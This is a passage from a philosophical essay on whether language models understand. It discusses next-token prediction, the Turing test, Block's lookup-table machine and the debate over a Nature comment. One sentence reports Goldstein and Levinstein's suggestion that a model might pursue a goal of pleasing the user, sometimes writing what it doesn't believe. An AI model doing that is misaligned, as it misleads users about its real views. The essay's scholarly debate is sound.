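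Alexander thinks learning offers a closer parallel. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when a prediction is wrong. A child learns to add partly because being able to add lets the child predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Later the child adds without any sense of predicting. Alexander admits this is oversimplified and calls the parallel with next-token prediction very close but not exact.

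Alexander also cites a study of a model's internals, in which researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. They found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by, in effect, rotating the curves. Nobody could have worked this out from the training objective. The example supports Alexander's distinction between task and procedure, but it is weak evidence of understanding, since a simple program can count characters.

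In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make a similar point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation, the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical hardware that carries out the procedure. We know a language model's hardware and training objective and can write down all its arithmetic, but we still fail to predict many of its abilities. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training objective need not lead to simple processing.

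Alexander's analogy shows that a simple task can produce complicated thought, because it did so in us. He also suggests that a language model's internal process, described abstractly, is probably a model of the world like ours, but the analogy can't establish that. Brains learn from sights and sounds that the world causes directly, while a base model learns from what people wrote. Alexander mentions this difference among the arguments he hasn't yet answered.

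### What "just" leaves out

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". They ask why people who want to be hard-nosed stop at next-token prediction instead of calling a model just a number cruncher, since it also multiplies numbers. They answer that developers adjusted the numbers to predict tokens, and that what a thing is depends partly on what people developed it to do. If so, they argue, we shouldn't stop at next-token prediction either.

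They compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts, but many people use it as a lubricant. The company seems to have left the basic product largely unchanged, so these philosophers still consider it a water displacer that happens to lubricate well. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers later adjust them to answer questions and give advice.

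This is a good reason to call an assistant a question answerer, but it concerns the assistant's purpose. A system such as a recorded message that gives a shop's opening hours can be meant to answer questions without understanding any.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that token prediction alone can't explain what a model is able to do. A model trained to answer questions about baseball could tell us who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. A model trained to give baking advice predicts tokens too, so token prediction can't explain the difference between them. They compare people who stop at token prediction to biologists who explained evolution entirely in terms of genes. Genes do get copied, but we also need to know how they work together in a genome and how whole organisms fare in the world. Similarly, a model produces its answer one token at a time, but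 it has also learned a large network of relations among tokens, and we need that network to explain why its paragraphs make sense.

A sceptic can accept most of this. The baseball model learned from baseball texts, and Titus would say it learned which words go together. The three philosophers set aside whether models grasp meaning, but they separate two charges that people often treat as one. Being a next-token predictor doesn't obviously entail being a parrot, since a system that uses meanings could predict words, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything.

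### Superfluity and exclusion

Many sceptics argue from how a model came about or how it works, not only from its output. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street, two of whom work at Google, examine such arguments as a group. They argue against deflationism, the view that no ascription of mental states to language models is correct. They defend a cautious form of inflationism, the view that at least some such ascriptions are correct.

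They begin with an ordinary habit. If a pen-pal writes coherently for years and seems to have views and interests, we assume that the pen-pal has a mind unless we learn something that defeats the assumption. Some deflationists point to brittle performance as a defeater. Others point to causes, and the four authors sort these causal arguments in two ways. An argument can claim that the mental state is *superfluous*, because we can explain the behaviour without it, or that something *excludes* the mental state, so that it can't be the explanation. And an argument can appeal to the model's training or to its mechanism. This gives four kinds of argument:

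| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A model describes feelings because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. We needn't suppose that it has any. | A model learned to write without ever having to work out what a speaker meant. Only a history of real communication gives understanding. |
| **Mechanism** | When a model seems to assert something, it has successfully predicted tokens. We needn't suppose that it believes what it writes. | A model's output comes from multiplying matrices, which involves no body. Only a creature with a body can feel pain. |

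Bender and her colleagues' argument about sharing thoughts with a listener is an exclusion argument based on training. Titus's argument fits best under superfluity, because she says word statistics explain the answers more simply than understanding does.

A superfluity argument has to meet two conditions. The first, *competition*, is that we can't accept both the sceptic's explanation and the mental one. The second, *better explanation*, is that the sceptic's explanation is the better of the two. Grzankowski and his co-authors think sceptics meet these conditions less often than they suppose.

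The first question is whether a physical explanation of behaviour competes with an explanation in terms of belief. When a man picks up an umbrella, we can explain his action by the firing of his neurons and also by his belief that it will rain. Most people accept both explanations. If "it's only multiplying matrices" shows that a model has no beliefs, then "it's only neurons firing" should show that the man has none, unless the sceptic can identify a relevant difference. Some philosophers do think that a complete physical explanation leaves no causal role for the man's belief, but a sceptic who agrees with them can no longer use this argument to distinguish models from people.

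Explanations from training have a similar problem. Predicting text of every kind includes many tasks, though "It learned to predict the next token" makes it sound like one narrow task. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be logic. A model could also complete the line about Socrates from memory, and the authors agree that it might not learn to reason from such examples. They claim only that training on next-token prediction gives us no reason to think a model can't learn to reason, so the fact that a model was trained this way doesn't count against the claim that it reasons.

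When two explanations do compete, sceptics usually say that theirs is better because it is simpler. But simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it predicts the next token" is a poor explanation because it fits anything a model might write. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model has to say where the owner will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it can keep track of what people believe, we should expect it to do well on other tasks about belief, and we can check whether it does, whereas the next-token explanation gives us no prediction to test.

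A sceptic might reply that being a probability function does rule something out, because it predicts that the model will fail when we change small details of the story. The authors answer that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model can be a next-token predictor whether or not that hypothesis is true. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of patterns in the text of three models, makes the same point about its own results. The fact that all three predict tokens doesn't explain why a pattern had the shape it did, or why the models differed.

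This reply works well against the slogan, but less well against Titus. She proposes that models respond only to where words occur. This is a definite claim about their procedure, and it competes with the claim that they respond to meaning. If Titus is right, models should make mistakes where familiar wording points to the wrong answer. A sceptic who argues this way needs evidence about what particular models do, and the fact that they predict tokens doesn't provide it.

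### The cases they concede, and the arguments from exclusion

The four authors accept that some superfluity arguments may succeed. Their example is a model that reports conscious experiences. Its training text contains many first-person descriptions of pain and joy, which plausibly fully explain the reports in a way that does compete with the claim that the model feels anything.

The case of pain may differ from reasoning because a system can reproduce what people say about pain by learning how they talk about it, whereas it has to arrive at the right number somehow to answer an unfamiliar arithmetic problem correctly. If so, the concession also applies to a model that writes "I understand your question". People write that all the time, so it is very weak evidence that the model understands. A good answer to an unusual question is harder to explain as a repetition of what people often write.

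Bender and her colleagues make an exclusion argument. Grzankowski and his co-authors reply that a model could learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write. They find this especially plausible for post-training on human ratings, where the reward comes from an estimate of what people prefer. This is a possibility, not a finding, but the exclusion argument succeeds only if it is false.

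The other problem is showing that the missing condition is necessary. A language model has no body, for example, but scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires one. The authors call the prospects for exclusion arguments bleak, which seems too strong. If cognitive science can't yet say what understanding requires, then nobody has shown either that models lack something essential or that they have everything they need.

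### Belief and desire as a test

Grzankowski and colleagues call their view modest inflationism. They separate mental states that plausible theories define in undemanding terms, such as belief and desire, from demanding ones such as consciousness and moral agency. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, for example, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the usual causal role of a belief. They admit that this may be an incomplete account of human belief, but argue that a system that met it would still have a real mental state, only a leaner one than ours. They list semantic understanding in neither group, so their view leaves open how much a system would need in order to understand a question.

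Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether language models meet even the undemanding standard. They think there is strong evidence that models have internal states that represent the world, and they argue that representing the world could help models predict words. But beliefs and desires also have to guide action in a reasonably stable way, and they find the evidence for that inconclusive.

Agents that write software give the best evidence in favour. They break a goal into parts, test their code and change the plan when something fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of what the agent wants and believes. But the goal comes from the user, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe each session as starting with no memory of earlier ones. The first worry seems weaker, since employees also pursue goals that other people set.

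Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to say what the model believes. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different answers, with the model sometimes writing what it doesn't believe. They leave both possibilities open and ask for experiments on how far a model's plans stay the same when the prompt changes.

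### From possible to actual understanding

The argument from excess can't show that any language model understands. The sixteen-row table that answers "yes" or "no" also returns probabilities, and it understands nothing. Returning probabilities is equally true of the table, the geography teacher and the latest language model, so it can't count for or against the model. Gomes and Shyam say that the slogans about tokens and parrots imply no fundamental limit on understanding, and that rejecting the slogans implies nothing positive about current systems. Keller and Eisenmann likewise conclude only that it is premature to dismiss the possibility.

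Modest inflationism goes further, but only by treating coherent conversation as evidence of a mind. This is good evidence with people, partly because we know of no one who learned to converse well while understanding nothing. A model, however, is known to have learned from an enormous amount of text by people who understood what they were writing. Even *Deflating Deflationism* accepts that a very simple chatbot, such as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, can fool people. An inflationist therefore has to explain why a model's good answers are better evidence of a mind than ELIZA's were.

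## Whether intelligence lies in the answers or in the process that produces them

ELIZA worked by spotting key words. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a user who types "My father is afraid of everybody". The program ranks "father" above "everybody", so it asks what else comes to mind when the user thinks of his father. ELIZA had only about two hundred lines of code, and people who set out to test it soon saw through it. An inflationist can therefore say that a modern model's answers are better evidence of a mind simply because they are better answers and stay good when someone tries to make the model fail.

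This reply assumes that good enough answers would settle the question. Block disagrees, arguing that a system could respond sensibly to anything said to it and still have no intelligence, because of how it produced its responses.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people now call the Turing test, a judge questions a machine and a person by text and has to say which is which.

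The questions can be about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the reply is 105621. The right answer is 105721. Whether or not Turing planned the mistake, a machine that added instantly and perfectly would reveal that it was a machine. Turing grants that a machine might fail the test because it thinks very differently from us, but says we needn't worry about this if a machine passes. So he counts a pass in the machine's favour without treating a failure as proof that it can't think.

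Turing defended the value of passing his test in a reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who wanted a machine to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. On that view, Turing says, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, we follow what he calls a polite convention that everyone thinks, and we go by what people say and do.

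He adds that examiners already play something like his game in oral examinations, to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". An examiner might ask a candidate who has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day why a spring day wouldn't do as well. Someone who has only memorised the poem will struggle, because the follow-up question depends on what they have just said.

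Turing argued that it would be unfair to accept conversation as evidence of thought in people but dismiss it in machines merely because we can't experience their thoughts ourselves. It doesn't follow that thinking is nothing more than good conversation. We may also know things about the machine that change how strongly its conversation counts as evidence.

Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Models have since exceeded that prediction. In *The Mimicry Trap*, a defence of machine intelligence, the neurobiologist Gilestro cites a study in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and a later one in which GPT-4.5 passed the three-player version when given suitable instructions. These results haven't ended the dispute,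 since many philosophers had rejected the test long before any machine passed it.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist updated Turing's reasoning. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They think it has no sharp threshold, but that we can recognise clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates. We can tell this without opening the calculator, because it does only one kind of thing.

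*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reproduces a passage in which four authors argue that we should judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge other people. We infer that people understand from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, they write, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They distinguish performance at the level of a Turing test from performance comparable to that of human experts, and argue that some current models have reached the higher level. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, and we don't deny it to a neighbour because she can't solve research problems in physics.

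Judging intelligence by answers is more than a polite convention. It has the form of an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. Suppose a student solves an equation, explains each step and then finds the error in somebody else's solution. Understanding explains all three. Memorisation might explain the first, but each of the others needs a separate explanation, and these become less believable as the tasks become more varied. We can make this argument without equating intelligence with good behaviour, just as a doctor can infer measles from a rash without thinking that measles is a rash.

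Chen and colleagues use imagined cases to answer critics who say that intelligence requires goals of one's own or a body. They argue that an oracle that answered every question correctly but spoke only when asked would still be intelligent, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They also dismiss the complaint that models need far more examples than children do, because a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took a year.

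Their definition of general intelligence has some problems. Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous page, points out that they define it by what humans can do, then call it bias to include tasks for which humans need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", but it objects more to the question itself than to their argument.

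Chen and colleagues' reply about world models matters more for the question of understanding. To critics who say that language models lack an internal picture of how things work, they answer that having a world model requires *only* the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This makes a certain kind of answer sufficient for having a world model, rather than just evidence of one, no matter what produces it. Block's machine is a counterexample to claims of this kind.

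### Block's conversation machine

Block improves the Turing test before attacking it. He removes the human judge, since some judges will fall for a program like ELIZA and others will reject an intelligent machine whose style seems odd. He also considers what a system can do rather than what it happens to do, because an intelligent being might be paralysed or prefer to play dumb. He then proposes that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

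This proposal is harder to refute than it looks. A good actor can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, which is a problem for anyone who defines pain by behaviour. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend to reason, flawlessly and on every subject, without being able to reason. Block's answer is a machine, which his programmers build and run as follows:

1. They fix the length of the test at, say, an hour. Only a finite number of strings of sentences can fit into an hour of typing.
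2. A very large team considers all of these strings and keeps every one that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team imagines how one particular person would answer. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
3. They record all of these conversations on tape.
4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
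5. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Suppose the judge asks whether Bertha slept well, and the machine replies that she did until the dog started barking. When the judge asks what kind of dog it is, the machine only compares strings of letters to find its reply, "A spaniel, and a stupid one". Somebody on the team chose that reply because they thought it was a good thing for Bertha to say at that point.

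Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types during the hour-long test, because a team of programmers has already considered every possible input and recorded a sensible reply. It therefore has the capacity that was supposed to be intelligence, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

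Block concludes that psychologism is true. Two systems could behave identically in all circumstances, actual or possible, and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. This view needn't be prejudiced against unfamiliar minds. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose minds turn out to work by quite different mechanisms. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. Psychologism rules out at least one kind of process as a basis for intelligence but allows many others.

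### Attempts to rescue the answers

One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by performance. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black in one game and White in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Once we learn this, we stop thinking he is a genius. So our ordinary idea of intelligence already lets us discount a performance because of how it was produced.

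Another objection is that the test shouldn't have a fixed length. The programmers can prepare the machine for a test of an hour, a day or ninety years, but they have to know the limit. Block answers that people have limits too, and nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. His critic can reply that a person with unlimited memory who never died would carry on indefinitely, while the machine would run out of tape. Block agrees, but says this claim is about mechanisms that a person has and the machine lacks, so the critic is now appealing to the process rather than the answers.

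Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One could support this by noting that the machine would report a lovely morning during a thunderstorm if its tape contained that reply. Block's extension of the machine to a robot partly answers this. If the robot's senses deliver only finitely many different signals, as a digital camera does, programmers could in principle also list every sequence of sights and sounds with a suitable response to each, so the robot would mention the storm.

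Another objection, which matters more for language models, is that if the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, the same might seem to be true of any machine that people build. Block replies that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as we have ours even though our parents and teachers helped to produce it. His machine is different because someone thought of each of its replies in advance.

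Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, but the model does learn from what people wrote. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports about the *Nature* piece, says that the people whose work the software aggregates are intelligent and the software isn't. Block's argument doesn't by itself support this. In a footnote, he says that his machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come about by cosmic accident, with no clever authors behind it. He calls the machine unintelligent because it does so little with its input. To apply his argument to a language model, we would have to know how much the model does with the text it receives, not just where its words came from.

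### What an impossible machine can prove

Nobody could build the machine. Its size is easiest to work out in tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ possible texts of one token and 10⁵ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁰ of two. Each extra token multiplies the number by another 100,000, so for texts of 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph, there are

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom could store one entry, the table would need 10⁴²⁰ universes.

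Most of those texts are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't help much. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The total is larger than 10⁵⁰⁰ because an hour's conversation is much longer than a paragraph. Storing the conversations as a tree avoids repeating their shared beginnings, but the number of branches still grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

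Block replies that his argument needs the machine only to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. Similarly, we can imagine a man who can't swim but whom lucky currents carry safely across every river he falls into. Although no such man will ever exist, the example shows that being a good swimmer is not the same thing as always reaching the far bank.

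However, the lucky man gives us no reason to doubt that the people we see crossing rivers can swim. An impossible case can refute a definition without changing what we should infer about real cases. If no machine could hold Block's table, then no good conversation we ever have will come from one, and we can ignore it when we infer the best explanation. The computer in Turing's prediction had a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, so it couldn't have passed his test by looking up whole conversations.

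One objection, which Block credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that intelligence should be redefined as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources required. Block answers that this change amounts to accepting psychologism, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He is right, though the condition is modest and we could check it by measuring the machine.

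He also doubts that the condition would work. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail it, since our own methods may only delay the explosion long enough to be useful. If delay is enough, some version of the table might pass. He then describes a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body and so replies exactly as you would, with no explosion. He says this machine is arguably unintelligent too, but admits he hasn't made the full case. The example is much less convincing than the tape. Like Searle's water pipes, the machine reproduces everything that goes on in a thinking person, so it is hard to be confident that it isn't thinking.

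The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying to Chen and colleagues on the Daily Nous page, agrees that the table's size is irrelevant. He says that once we know *some* unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how large such a system has to be. He adds that language models show that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be smaller than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

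### Whether a language model is such a table

Philosophers now call Block's machine "Blockhead". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner propose starting from the hypothesis that a language model is a Blockhead and seeing whether the evidence refutes it. This hypothesis is reasonable because developers train models on trillions of tokens, including huge numbers of questions with their answers. Neural networks can also memorise millions of randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to learn, and language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word. If a student copied answers from a key they found online, we wouldn't take the result as a sign of intelligence.

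We can rule out a complete table by arithmetic. Millière and Buckner give 340 billion parameters for Google's PaLM 2 and mention a rumour of well over a trillion for GPT-4, so 10¹² is a fair round number for a large model. At two bytes each, that many parameters hold about 1.6 × 10¹³ binary digits. Suppose, very generously, that a table needed only one binary digit per entry:

| Length of text | Possible texts | Room for a complete table? |
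|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | Yes |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | Yes |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | No |
| 100 tokens | 10⁵⁰⁰ | No |

The model would run out of room at the third token. It also couldn't store the 10¹⁵ sensible twenty-word sentences in Block's estimate, even if every conversation ended after one remark.

A model can't store its whole training text either. Gilestro estimates that the training text for Llama 3.1 70B takes up between 4 and 15 terabytes, some 30 to 100 times the model's own size of about 140 gigabytes. The model must therefore compress what it reads, but he notes that an ordinary file-compression program does that too, without comprehending anything. A model can also memorise a particular exam question even if it can't memorise everything.

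The arithmetic excludes a table with a separate entry for every text, but not shallow rules. The system that flipped a bit to decide whether a row had an even number of 1s needed almost no memory, because it treated vast numbers of rows alike. ELIZA is also tiny, and it can respond to anything anyone types because it treats vast numbers of sentences alike. A system that gives good answers to far more inputs than it could store must be using rules, but those rules might be about meaning or about wording.

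A sceptic would therefore do better to compare a language model to an enormous ELIZA than to Block's table. If each rule took up a thousand parameters, a large model would have room for a billion rules, along with a stock of memorised passages. Block suggested in 1981 that a machine with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well in a Turing test as most people, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble.

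Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are more than Blockheads because they can flexibly blend patterns from their training text into something new. This is a good reason to reject the lookup table, but a weaker reason to reject the enormous ELIZA, which could also produce new sentences by combining old patterns. The two hypotheses predict different results when a problem is reworded but otherwise unchanged, which matters when designing tests.

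Sceptics sometimes argue that a model can only interpolate, meaning that it fills in gaps between examples it has seen. In the Leiter Reports discussion, a commenter who defends this view says that most of what humans do, including in science, is interpolation too. Another participant, who has written with Millière, doubts that the idea is still useful, because a text has so many features that nearly every new text falls outside the range of the training examples in some respect. Almost anything a model does with a new text would then count as going beyond those examples. He prefers to ask which procedures researchers can find inside the model.

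Block would presumably agree that the internal process is the right place to look, but he says little about what to look for. He says his machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, suggests that this richness may involve abstract principles for learning and solving problems, and wishes he could say more. That is enough for his purpose because his machine is clearly not intelligent, but a language model is a less clear case.

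### Whether people and models are equally opaque

The *Nature* argument compares people and models by what they say and do. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that this treats them as equal black boxes when only the human mind is one. We don't fully understand how minds produce behaviour, and we get our concept of intelligence from them. But engineers design and build language models, and we know that the models work by optimising the prediction of tokens. He thinks this is enough to explain what they do, without mentioning understanding. To establish general intelligence in a machine, he argues, we would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

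Probably no machine could meet this condition. A brain presumably couldn't either, since the firing of neurons also explains why the man picks up his umbrella. Vannacci can answer that people would still count as intelligent, because "intelligence" refers to whatever they have. Block considers a similar idea when a critic asks what he would say if humans turned out to work like his machine. But if the word refers to whatever process occurs in people, we would have to compare that process with the model's before denying that the model has it.

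Vannacci also treats the task developers set a model as if it were the procedure the model learned in training, although he accepts that a model's complexity makes it hard to trace how it reached an output.

On the Daily Nous page, Maudlin argues that knowing how a system came about can change what its answers show about its intelligence. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown. But if they learned that many people had spent years making convincing fakes, and that some might be in the shop, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, he says, it is relevant that an answer came from a human being with a normal brain and no phone. In his view, we infer intelligence rather than define it by behaviour, and the inference has to take account of everything we know about the source.

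The point can be put in figures. Evidence changes the odds that someone understands according to the rule

new odds = old odds × P(good answers | understands) ÷ P(good answers | doesn't understand).

Suppose that students who understand a subject write a good exam paper nine times in ten, while those who don't understand it do so once in a thousand. A good paper then multiplies the odds that a student understands the subject by 900. If the answer key leaks and half of the students who don't understand the subject write a good paper, the same paper multiplies those odds by only 1.8. A model's training resembles a leaked key for questions that people have often answered in writing, but much less so for new questions. This argument therefore weakens good answers as evidence of understanding more for familiar questions than for new ones, and it eliminates that evidence only if the model would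 do just as well without understanding.

Maudlin thinks the inference would be much more plausible for a living thing, even an alien made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Gilestro tests this with a thought experiment in which we recover one of today's language models from an extraterrestrial probe, with the same behaviour and internal structure but no record of how it was made. He suspects that many people would be more willing to call it intelligent. He accepts that a system's history is evidence, but asks how much it should count once we also have evidence from the system's behaviour and internal structure. History matters mainly as a clue to the process. If we could see that the process was the same in both cases, it would be odd to call the model from space intelligent but not the one from California.

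### The mimicry trap

When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could be good enough to persuade him by itself, he said no, because of the lookup table. Gilestro worries about sceptics who would also reject every other kind of evidence. He calls their mistake the mimicry trap. The sceptic is already committed to the view that a certain kind of being can't have some ability. When the being does things that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the sceptic reclassifies them as imitation, in such a way that no evidence could ever count.

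Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston. In 1772, printers refused to publish her poems because they didn't believe an African woman could have written them, and eighteen prominent men questioned her before attesting that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He could have read the poems for their merit, but he had already decided their worth based on what he thought she could be. Gilestro says that nothing at issue with language models is comparable to the wrong done to her, and that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning.

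Gilestro sees the same form in an argument by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which he reconstructs in three steps: intelligence requires processing meanings; language models process only the formal structure of text; therefore they aren't intelligent, however well they perform. The conclusion follows, but no observation could count against it unless we can test the second step. Gilestro challenges sceptics to name, before the results come in, the evidence that would change their minds. It must be measurable, and it must also count as evidence of intelligence in people and animals.

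Several of the sceptics discussed earlier do well on this test. Titus, for example, described the kind of experiment that could count against her view. Gilestro himself lists serious grounds for doubt, such as a model's lack of contact with the things it describes, and says that people who hold these doubts avoid the trap if they can say what evidence would bear on them.

Searle thinks that no finding about a program could show that it understands by virtue of being that program. This isn't obviously a fault in his view, because his claim is about what understanding is, and we don't expect to refute such claims by experiment. Block's verdict that his own machine isn't intelligent also couldn't be overturned by anything the machine might say, and almost everybody accepts it. Gilestro replies to Block that any real system that passed a rigorous Turing test would have to be doing something more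 interesting than looking up answers. This is true, but it affects only what we should infer about real systems and doesn't refute Block's point about the nature of intelligence.

A critic can also accuse a system of mimicry without appealing to a hidden essence. Gilestro argues that "real understanding" is an idle idea if it makes no observable difference to a system's behaviour or mechanism. In Block's example, however, the difference is observable, because anyone who opened the machine would find the tape. A sceptic who says that language models work by shallow rules is likewise making a claim about mechanism, which could turn out to be false.

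People who believe that models think should also say in advance what evidence would count against their view. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models confidently state falsehoods by pointing out that people have false memories and illusions. That may be fair, but if a human counterpart excuses every failure, no failure could count against the models. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher who commented on the Daily Nous page, objects to the comparison because models can make kinds of mistakes that people never make. Chen and colleagues could reply, with Turing, that a machine may think very differently from us, but they would still have to say which mistakes a thinking machine wouldn't make.

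## What a system must represent in order to predict text well

An enormous ELIZA would have to continue any text using rules about wording alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that very good prediction requires much more. He asks us to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective announces the murderer's name, which the model has to predict. It seems the model could do this reliably only if it had followed the plot.

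In a 2023 interview, transcribed in the blog post *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), Sutskever says that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He grants that the model learns statistics, but says that to capture them, a system has to learn what it is about people and the world that produces them.

Williamson hides one symbol in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook. Any mathematician can see that the symbol must name a point, but only someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which point. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a student who asks a physics professor a new question. The page argues that a system that could predict the professor's answer the first time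 it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

"Have to" is logically too strong, because Block's table could contain the professor's answer by accident. But the claim is plausible for any system small enough to build. The harder questions are whether real models predict this well and whether their training leads them to do so.

### How training scores a prediction

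Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. If we take the logarithm to base 2, the penalty is in bits, and we can call it the model's surprise. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. The loss is the average surprise per token. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × [log₂ P(t₁) + log₂ P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log₂ P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)].

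Surprise also measures how well a model can compress text. A program that uses the model's probabilities to store a text needs a number of bits for each token about equal to that token's surprise. Pietsch (2026) reports in *Words as Difference Makers* that Sutskever describes prediction this way, as a search for the hidden laws that allow the shortest description of the data.

No predictor can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because people could often have written something else. Even a perfect predictor of fair coin tosses has a loss of 1 bit per toss. As Williamson explains, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, and a model reaches it only if its probabilities match the true ones.

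### A source with a hidden state

A small example shows what matching the true probabilities requires. Suppose a machine prints 1s and 0s and is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. In state A it prints a 1 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.3. After each symbol, it switches state with probability 0.1. We know these rules but not the starting state, so we begin with even odds on A and B.

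The first symbol is a 1. An ideal predictor then works as follows:

1. **Update on the symbol.** The probability of a 1 was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and state A accounts for 0.4 of it. So the probability that the machine was in state A is 0.4 ÷ 0.55 = 0.727.
2. **Allow for a switch.** The machine is now in state A if it was there and stayed, or was in B and switched: 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.
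3. **Predict.** The next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

The same steps give the predictions after other beginnings:

| Symbols so far | Probability that the machine is now in A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
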